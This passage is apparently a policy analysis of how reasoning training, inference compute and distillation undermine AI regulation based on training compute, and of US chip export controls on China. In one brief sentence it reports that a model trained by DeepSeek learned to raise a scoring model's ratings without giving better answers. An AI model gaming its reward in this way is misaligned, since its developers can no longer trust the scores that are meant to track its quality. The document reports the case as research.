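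Epoch explains that developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. Reasoning training then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. To illustrate, Epoch supposes in round numbers that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. A developer using the new methods could then match it with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The estimate of a tenth is rough and varies with the test.

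OpenAI could in theory have built a still better model by applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5. But generating attempts and running experiments cost more with a larger model, and OpenAI would also have needed more problems suitable for training. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and customers had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

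A company's newest and best model therefore need not be its largest, which matters for rules based on compute. This pattern extended beyond GPT-5. Epoch AI finds that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models took less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth took more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its competitors. Models trained with about as much compute as GPT-4 are still above the EU's threshold by outside estimates. Compute could therefore still identify a broad group of leading models in 2025, but it had become a poor guide to which of them was the most capable.

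Epoch cites projections that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and training would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of this spending went to experiments, which largely do not count toward the legal thresholds.

### Why the gains could not stay so cheap

Reasoning training works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. In the formula above, if all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek's base model solved about one AIME problem in six before reinforcement learning began, so the training had some correct answers to reinforce. Guo and colleagues attribute this to pre-training on a lot of mathematics and computer code. They add that the web pages in the data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. A developer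 therefore still needs a large pre-trained model, its own or someone else's, before it can add a reasoning stage that takes little added compute.

Reasoning training also used little compute because it was new. OpenAI said that it used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which came four months earlier. Epoch AI takes this figure to cover reasoning training only. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working towards spending hundreds of millions or more.

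Epoch estimated in 2025 that reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, total training compute soon becomes a limit. If reasoning training starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, it matches pre-training after eight months. From then on it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch estimated was growing about fourfold a year. At least one company has reportedly passed that point. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article and so a weak source, Cursor disclosed that it had used more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training the base model.

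This growth makes the operation count more informative again. When reasoning training took a few per cent of the total, a developer could increase it tenfold with little effect on the count. Once it takes half, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five. Any threshold that includes post-training would count that increase, but one limited to pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would exclude it.

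Problems to train on and reliable ways to score answers may run short before chips do. When DeepSeek used a second model to score how helpful answers were, the scores kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, because the model being trained had learned to raise its scores without giving better answers. DeepSeek therefore kept that part of R1's training short.

### Returns and frontier compute in 2026

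Researchers disagree about how much more reinforcement learning can improve models. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that its returns are poor. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in computing at run time raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, a rise from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord thinks developers could make such large increases only because they started with almost no reinforcement learning, and that most future gains will have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

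Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Training methods have also probably improved since then. In an experiment Epoch cites, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as the one DeepSeek had used, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

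Better evidence is only starting to appear. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on what they call the first large systematic study of how reinforcement learning scales with compute. They fitted the results with S-shaped curves, in which gains from a given method eventually level off. They also note that the field had nothing comparable to the pre-training scaling laws for predicting these gains. Those laws were a large part of the case for compute thresholds, so the thresholds have had much less support for this stage of training.

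Progress has not slowed, although the exact returns to reasoning training are uncertain. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), attributes major gains in the preceding months to more reinforcement learning. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This gap probably overstates the effect of reasoning training, because developers have put their best efforts into reasoning models.

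It is less clear whether the largest training runs have started growing again. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. But in mid-2026 it still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the average growth rate since 2020, fivefold a year, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by then. That average can include a year without growth, and companies may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate the compute used. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only in September 2026, so the mid-2026 list cannot be used to check Epoch's forecast.

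Leading companies have far more chips than before. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, but that within a few years they may hold so much that their growth depends on total chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, compared with a long-run rate of about fivefold for training runs. A threshold that rose automatically by a factor of five each year could therefore soon exceed the training compute of every existing model. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run would have stayed at 5 × 10^25 from the release of Grok 4 to the middle of 2026, while models kept improving.

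## Compute spent when a model runs

Part of a reasoning model's ability comes from the long answers it writes each time someone uses it, and Epoch AI estimated that this part was about as large as the gain from reasoning training. Reasoning training adds to a model's operation count, but inference compute, the computing power used to write the answers, does not. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code of practice attach duties to training compute and none to inference. If enough inference compute can make a small model perform like a large one, a training-compute threshold will miss the small model, however carefully regulators define training.

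### Ways to buy a better answer

The simplest way to spend more compute when a model runs is to let it write more before it answers, as reasoning models do. Generating 20,000 tokens takes roughly forty times as much compute as generating 500.

A user can also run the model many times on the same question. If one attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

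1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is about 40 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. The user still has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. A programmer can run tests on each candidate program, and a mathematician can use software that checks proofs. Without such a checker, the user can choose the most common answer, but this fails if the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

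Search combines longer work with many attempts. A program explores partial solutions, uses the model to judge which look promising, and extends those. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, looked ahead through possible moves and replies in this way, calling its model thousands of times.

The best method depends on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the ten short runs raised the success rate from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the gain was less than three percentage points, because each run needed many tokens before it made progress. The ten runs counted as a success if any one of them found the answer, so a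 user with no way to check which answer is correct would gain less.

### Ord's argument about deployed models

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University makes the best-known argument that inference compute undermines training thresholds. He considers two cases, one in which companies use the extra compute to answer users and one in which they use it internally to produce training data for the next model.

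For models in use, he suggests a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Suppose someone runs a model trained with 10^24 operations on 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform like one pre-trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations. That is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26, although the model's actual training compute is below both.

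No company could afford this for every user. For a model of GPT-4's class, Ord assumes 10 trillion training tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens. He roughly calculates that answers will have used more computing than pre-training after about 10 billion of them, or about 30 billion counting the extra operations that each training token takes. Making all of those answers 10,000 times longer would take far more computing than training did. But someone with a single question could use trillions of tokens on it before the computing approached the amount used to train the model. Ord therefore expects the threat to come first from very large increases on a few important tasks. This is awkward for regulators, because a criminal planning one attack doesn't need to serve millions of users.

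In the February essay, Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training thresholds. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), he argued only that it complicated them. He noted that large models benefit from inference compute too, so the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training. He also gave more weight to plateaus, the points beyond which more inference compute stops helping. Companies are raising these points, and Ord's example is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute on a set of puzzles as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But because these are two different models, the comparison doesn't show that either one kept improving across the whole range.

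### How much training a longer answer can replace

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how much training compute a developer can save by using more inference compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) draws on that work and reports that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, after which most abilities stop improving. Mathematics and programming keep improving beyond that point, and using 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

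Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that smaller models that reason at length can outperform models fourteen times larger, citing work by Snell and colleagues on how best to spend inference compute. The larger models ran at standard settings, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller ones would still do better if both had more time.

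The most recent estimate, in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), uses reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla did the research during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's governance team has proposed a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Substitution matters more for this treaty than for the AI Act, because the treaty depends on the assumption that the models it allows are safe.

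Ruiloba Portilla collected published test results, grouped the models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 operations reached a score of 70 per cent with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. These counts appear to cover the whole test, not a single question. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the published counts give only 1.2. Either value fits Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate that, for small savings in training compute, ten to a hundred times more inference replaces about ten times more training.

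| Estimate | Increase in inference | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's rule of thumb, from Forethought | 27-fold | 10-fold |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100- to 1,000-fold | about 100-fold |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and code | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond | 14-fold, in tokens | 10-fold |

Tokens are an imperfect measure of computing, because a smaller model needs fewer operations for each one. If developers increase a model's size and its training data together, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so it can use 14 times as many tokens with less than five times as much computing as the larger model.

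A more serious weakness of Ruiloba Portilla's estimate is that it compares different models instead of testing one model with more time. Each group can mix older and newer models with different post-training, and the training compute figures for most closed models are outside estimates. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, one of the main ways to use inference compute.

### Why substitution runs out

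The data suggest that extra tokens stop making up for less training compute well before a factor of 1,000, which would take about 3,000 times as many tokens if 14 times as many always replaced a factor of ten. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores flatten beyond some number of tokens in every half-year of releases, and that in most periods the run with the most tokens did not get the highest score. Once a small model's curve has flattened below the score of a larger one, more tokens will not close the gap. Repeated sampling has a similar limit, because extra attempts do not help when a model has no chance of solving the problem in any single attempt.

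The two gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger one took about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. These estimates rest on only two settings for each model, but they suggest that extra inference compute narrows the gap between small and large models on easy tasks and widens it on hard ones, which probably include most of the tasks that worry regulators.

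Caparelli Piochi is less reassured, arguing that developers can combine a training run below the threshold with heavy inference to reach frontier performance without falling under the stricter rules. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 with training compute below the EU's threshold. But R1 is poor evidence that inference compute can replace training compute. o1 also reasons at length, so a difference in inference compute can't explain the match.

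For most tasks, then, compute spent when a model runs seems to weaken a training threshold by a factor of ten to a hundred. This partly overlaps with the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training, because Epoch AI's estimate of that gain already included the effect of longer answers. Legislators could offset a loss of this size by lowering the threshold. In mathematics and programming, the factor may reach the thousands, and a threshold low enough to offset that would cover hundreds of models.

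### Counting inference compute in law

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to add unusually heavy inference to a model's training total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally needs about 10^11 to produce an answer. If the developer increases this a thousandfold, they would treat the increase as equal to a hundredfold increase in training, which brings the model to 10^26. (Their printed figures describe a ten-thousandfold increase, from 10^11 to 10^15, but they count it as a thousandfold.)

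Ord objects that this rule would regulate dangerous uses of objects, while thresholds exist to regulate dangerous objects themselves. A developer also can't calculate inference compute in advance, as it can training compute, because one customer may ask for a recipe and another may use a million tokens on a proof. The combined figure might predict ability better than training compute alone, but nobody could measure it by the time the law requires it.

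Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference compute. This rule would depend only on the model. But developers now give most of their leading models such training, so the rule would work much like a general threshold of 10^24.

Governments could instead regulate inference through the companies that run models for others. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models and finds that the commercial technology needed for fifteen is already in production. None would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and the ratings do not cover people who run models on their own computers. Ansari made the ratings alone, and a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Ansari would still keep training thresholds as a first screen.

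### Feeding the answers back into training

In Ord's other case, a laboratory uses inference compute internally. It can run a reasoning model at great length on mathematics and programming problems, check the solutions, and add the best ones to the training data for its next model. If this only relieves a shortage of good text, pre-training can grow again and training thresholds work as before. Ord is more concerned about a loop in which each model produces the training data for a better one.

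AlphaGo Zero shows how such a loop works. DeepMind started with an untrained network and had it play 25,000 games of Go against itself, using search to choose each move. The search made the network play much better than it could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, so that it could find good moves without searching. The improved network played better still when search was added again, and the next round started from that stronger play.

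After 40 days the program had stopped improving. With search, its rating was 5,185 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Training had moved much of what the search discovered into the weights, so the program could use it without extra computation at run time.

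Diminishing returns are a weaker answer to this case. A plateau limits what users can get from a deployed model, but in the loop, the next model learns from answers produced near that plateau and may have a higher one. Returns can therefore diminish sharply within each round while the models keep improving from one round to the next. This improvement ends only when training no longer transfers the gains to the next model.

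The EU would count much of this compute, because its guidelines include the generation of private synthetic data, but the amount could be small. Ord assumes that pre-training a GPT-4-class model takes 10 trillion tokens. The larger gpt-oss model, which uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, could generate that many with about 10^23 operations, or 1 per cent of the EU's threshold. A laboratory could therefore report its compute honestly and still gain far more ability than one would expect from the added operations.

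It is uncertain whether the loop works for language models. Ord noted in October 2025 that no laboratory was known to have used it successfully on them. It might plateau quickly, need a larger model at each round, or work only where a program can check the answers. Ruiloba Portilla offers circumstantial evidence that the conditions for the loop now exist. Models have shrunk by about 40 per cent a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. The cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, has fallen about 73-fold a year at the median, though estimates vary enormously. Both trends make synthetic data cheaper, but companies also want small, cheap models for their customers, so neither trend shows that a laboratory is running the loop. Outsiders might not learn for some time that one was, because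 on Ord's reading the AI Act's threshold triggers oversight only once a model is on the European market.

### One model, many test scores

If a model's ability depends on how much computing it may use, so does its score on a safety test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this in early 2026 with the security company Irregular. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models attempted hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 per cent of the tasks went unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved at 50 million. Older models gained less from larger budgets, so evaluators previously had some reason to keep budgets small.

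AISI later estimated the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts this at about 2 hours for the leading models with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier found that this length doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so the larger budget makes as much difference as about 13 months of progress. The trend over the past year is also about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is less certain than it looks because it comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task in AISI's suite, which takes a person 12 hours.

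Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, raised the budget for Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 tokens to 5 million and found an average gain of about 12 percentage points. A tenfold increase on FrontierMath produced a similar gain, but on only twelve problems. The gain over the usual budget was about 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical answers, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair. Models stopped improving early on HealthBench, and the usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro was already generous.

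Their scoring also favoured the models. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, and in half of the runs the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. A doctor asking about a patient has no such feedback, but an attacker often does, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails. The high scores are therefore most realistic for cyberattacks, one of the main dangers the tests are meant to detect.

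A test at one fixed compute budget underestimates a model's ability if its score is still rising at the cut-off. This weakens the case for using training compute as a first filter, because that case relies on later tests to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. A regulator might use the training-compute threshold to flag a dangerous model and then clear it because the test stopped too soon.

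Caparelli Piochi recommends that developers declare the largest inference budget they allow and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. This would extend an existing duty in the EU, where, as Ord points out, the code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account. A company that runs its own model can enforce a maximum, but users of a downloadable model set their own budget, so for those models Caparelli Piochi proposes only that the developer disclose the information in the documentation. Prices are also falling, so a budget that few attackers could afford at the time of testing may be cheap a year later.

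A single high-budget test run is affordable. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. But a reliable result takes many tasks and several runs of each, so AISI is trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs and to find the smallest budget beyond which a model solves no new tasks. That budget may be very large for long tasks. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. At AISI's average price, a billion-token attempt would cost about $200.

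## Chip export limits as more computing moves to inference

Governments can also regulate chips, which are needed for both training and inference. The shift towards inference still affects the US limits on chip exports to China, in force since October 2022, because the main limit is based only on how fast a chip calculates. That speed matters much more for training a model than for generating text with it.

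### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number it works on. Many AI chips can do twice as many operations a second if they halve the bit length, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same TPP at either length. The H100, the Nvidia chip that many leading AI companies used from 2023, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its rated speed. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) gives its TPP as 15,832, which is 989.5 × 16.

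Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 148 × 16, or 2,368, about 15 per cent of the H100's. The main US export limit is a TPP of 4,800, but a lower limit of 2,400 applies to chips built like the H20, so Nvidia had put the chip just below the lower limit.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has slower links, and DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the condition about links (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). It also limited performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area,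 to keep buyers from getting around the rule by combining many small chips. These changes stopped sales of the H800 and led Nvidia to introduce the H20.

### Why memory speed matters for generating text

To generate one token, a chip has to read every active weight from memory and do about two operations with each. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, and serves a single user. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so reading the weights takes about 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only about half a millisecond. The H100 does the arithmetic in less than a tenth of a millisecond, but it reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds. On paper, the H20 generates about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48.

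Companies usually run a model for several users at once. A chip can read the weights once and use them to calculate the next token for many users, so each added user requires more calculation but no extra reading of the weights. In this example, arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. A busy service that gives short answers would therefore do much better with H100s.

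Long answers shift the balance back towards memory. While a model writes, the chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token and reads them again for each new one. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each answer needs its own intermediate results, which grow with its length. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the results for a 20,000-token answer take up about 6.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, so ten such answers need nearly as much memory as the weights. DeepSeek's models compress these results heavily, which reduces the effect, but reasoning models still suit the H20 better than earlier chatbots did.

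Pre-training is different because the chip processes thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic takes up most of the time. TPP remains a good measure of a chip's usefulness for pre-training, and the H20 is a poor chip for it. Reinforcement learning lies between pre-training and inference, since the model has to generate millions of attempts before it can learn from them.

### Memory controls and the H20

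BIS first restricted memory on 2 December 2024, when it placed controls on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply it with data quickly. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that AI hardware needs both memory and logic, which does the calculating, and that US controls had until then concentrated on logic. The new control made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips. It didn't cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20. BIS was probably not responding to reasoning models, because OpenAI had released its preview of o1 less than three months earlier and fast memory also helps with training.

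On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors on 15 April that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Officials had therefore recognised the importance of features that TPP does not measure. They cited the risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer, so inference may have been only part of their concern.

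Three months later the government changed its mind. Nvidia announced in mid-July that officials had assured it of licences, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The chip had not changed since April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets and argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. His reasons did not concern whether officials could measure the chip properly.

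### The H200 and a second number

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a successor to the H100, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau had normally refused licences for such chips, but it now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

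| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although the H200 reads its memory about 43 per cent faster, so a limit based on TPP alone covers both chips or neither. BIS's new memory limit counts all the memory a chip uses, inside or outside the package, and a company that leaves a connection to memory out of the figure for links must include it in the figure for memory. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before each shipment leaves the United States, so memory bandwidth is no harder to check than arithmetic speed.

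However, both limits lie just above the AMD MI325X, which the rule names along with the H200 as an example of what it allows. BIS seems to have set them to fit products the president had already decided to permit, rather than basing them on an estimate of what China could do with those products. Other conditions protect American customers. For example, for any given chip, a company may ship China at most half the total computing power that it has shipped to customers in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a statement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that export controls should evolve with technology, but the benefit he claimed was a stronger American "technology ecosystem". The same rule that added the missing measurement also opened the way for sales of a chip with nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

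### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

A country that cannot buy the best chips might still obtain a model trained on them by someone else. The Biden administration tried to prevent this with the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in its last days in January 2025. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for allies and smaller orders. It also controlled exports of model weights, which a thief or customer can quickly send abroad.

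Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the control on weights applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10^26 operations. BIS chose training compute because it considered it a reasonable proxy for performance, and the law firm expected BIS to raise the threshold over time. According to the rule's text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), the control extended beyond the United States to weights that a foreign company produced in a data centre with controlled chips, and to altered versions of those weights.

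But the rule exempted published weights, along with every closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. This was sensible, since restricting a model's export achieves little when anyone can download a better one. It also meant that a company anywhere, possibly a Chinese one, could remove the export licence requirement for a closed model by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

When BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025, no known model had reached 10^26 operations. DeepSeek published R1 a week later. R1 fell outside the control because its weights were public and because training it had taken only about a twenty-fifth of the threshold. The control might still have mattered for larger closed models, such as xAI's Grok-3 from February 2025, but its effect on them is unknown because BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule. Companies had until 15 May to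 comply with most of it, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, reports that BIS called the requirements "burdensome". That is an objection to the burden of licensing chips and models around the world, and it doesn't show that BIS had lost confidence in the 10^26 threshold or given up on guarding weights.

BIS kept a smaller control on weights in its H200 rule. If a Chinese buyer rents out its H200s, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will share weights trained on those chips with anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would also stop them from publishing the weights. It depends on which chips produced the weights, so a company cannot avoid it by training with fewer operations.

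### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company can also use chips in another country without importing them. According to the National Law Review article, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries bought large numbers of advanced chips and rented computing time to Chinese customers. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no chips, software or technology.

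On 16 November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule against this practice, and the rule took effect on publication on 19 November. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights. It also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The listed countries include China, Russia and Iran, and the rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in them.

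The limit of 12 million TPP allows access to 757 H100s, each rated at 15,832 TPP. The Diffusion Rule had let a customer in most countries buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. On 757 chips of similar speed, DeepSeek's pre-training of V3 would take nearly five months and the reasoning training of R1-Zero less than six days. The limit is therefore low for a company that wants to pre-train a frontier model, but high enough for one that wants to add reasoning to a model someone else has published.

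TPP measures speed, so the duty depends on how much capacity a customer can use, not on how long they use it. On its face, renting 800 H100s for a weekend would trigger the duty, while renting 700 for a year would not. The rule covers both training and inference, with an exception for systems that only recommend products or content. It also adds up capacity across data centres that work as one, so operators can't avoid it by splitting chips between sites.

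Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The duty continues after delivery. According to another article in the National Law Review (2026), an operator needs permission if it later begins to offer restricted access on chips it already has.

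BIS may not have the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. Politics also influenced the rule's timing. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned a week earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to an Associated Press report in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly. Companies had been renting chips to China for years, so no recent advance in AI explains why the rule came in November.

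### What failed was the measure

Rules can still rely on chips. A country with more and better chips can train larger models and run them for longer, whichever use it favours. Laboratories can measure both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, and chip sellers and data-centre operators can carry out the duties that the rules impose. The H20 exposed a fault in TPP, which counts only arithmetic speed, and a limit on memory bandwidth fixes most of it. The government also acted fairly quickly, within seven months of the o1 preview, because it could restrict the H20 by writing to one company. An international body that needed its members' consent could hardly have acted as quickly.

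The fix is still incomplete because the November 2026 rule again counts only TPP. A data centre reaches the limit with 758 H100s or 758 H200s, although the H200s would generate long answers faster. The H20 falls below the limits on the US control list, so the rule apparently doesn't count it. About 5,060 H20s have the same TPP as 757 H100s, but eight times as much total memory bandwidth. BIS can add chips by notifying suppliers, so it could include the H20 without a new rule.

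Diversion and hidden ownership are harder to fix with a better measure of chip performance, because even a perfect measurement doesn't show which country a chip is in or who is using it. This problem would exist even if AI had not changed since 2022, but the growth of inference makes it worse. A customer can run useful inference on a few rented chips for short periods, while pre-training a frontier model takes thousands of linked chips for months, which is much easier to notice.

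## Distillation: passing capability to models trained with less compute

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer that cannot buy or rent enough chips can distill a model that someone else has already trained. The student often becomes far more capable than its own training compute would suggest, because it benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. A threshold that counts only the student's operations leaves out the teacher's compute.

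### Two ways to learn from a teacher

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary training text shows a model only which token came next. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the text might continue with "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90 per cent, Sydney 7 per cent and most other words almost nothing. A student that learns to match these figures also learns that Sydney is a more plausible answer than "yellow", so it learns more from each token. Training adjusts the student to reduce this quantity at each position in the text:

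loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary. Ordinary pre-training uses the same formula, but assigns a probability of one to the actual next token and zero to every other token.

Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 per cent of the computing that BERT needed. Developers mostly use this method on their own models, because it requires the teacher model's full list of probabilities, and commercial services return few or none.

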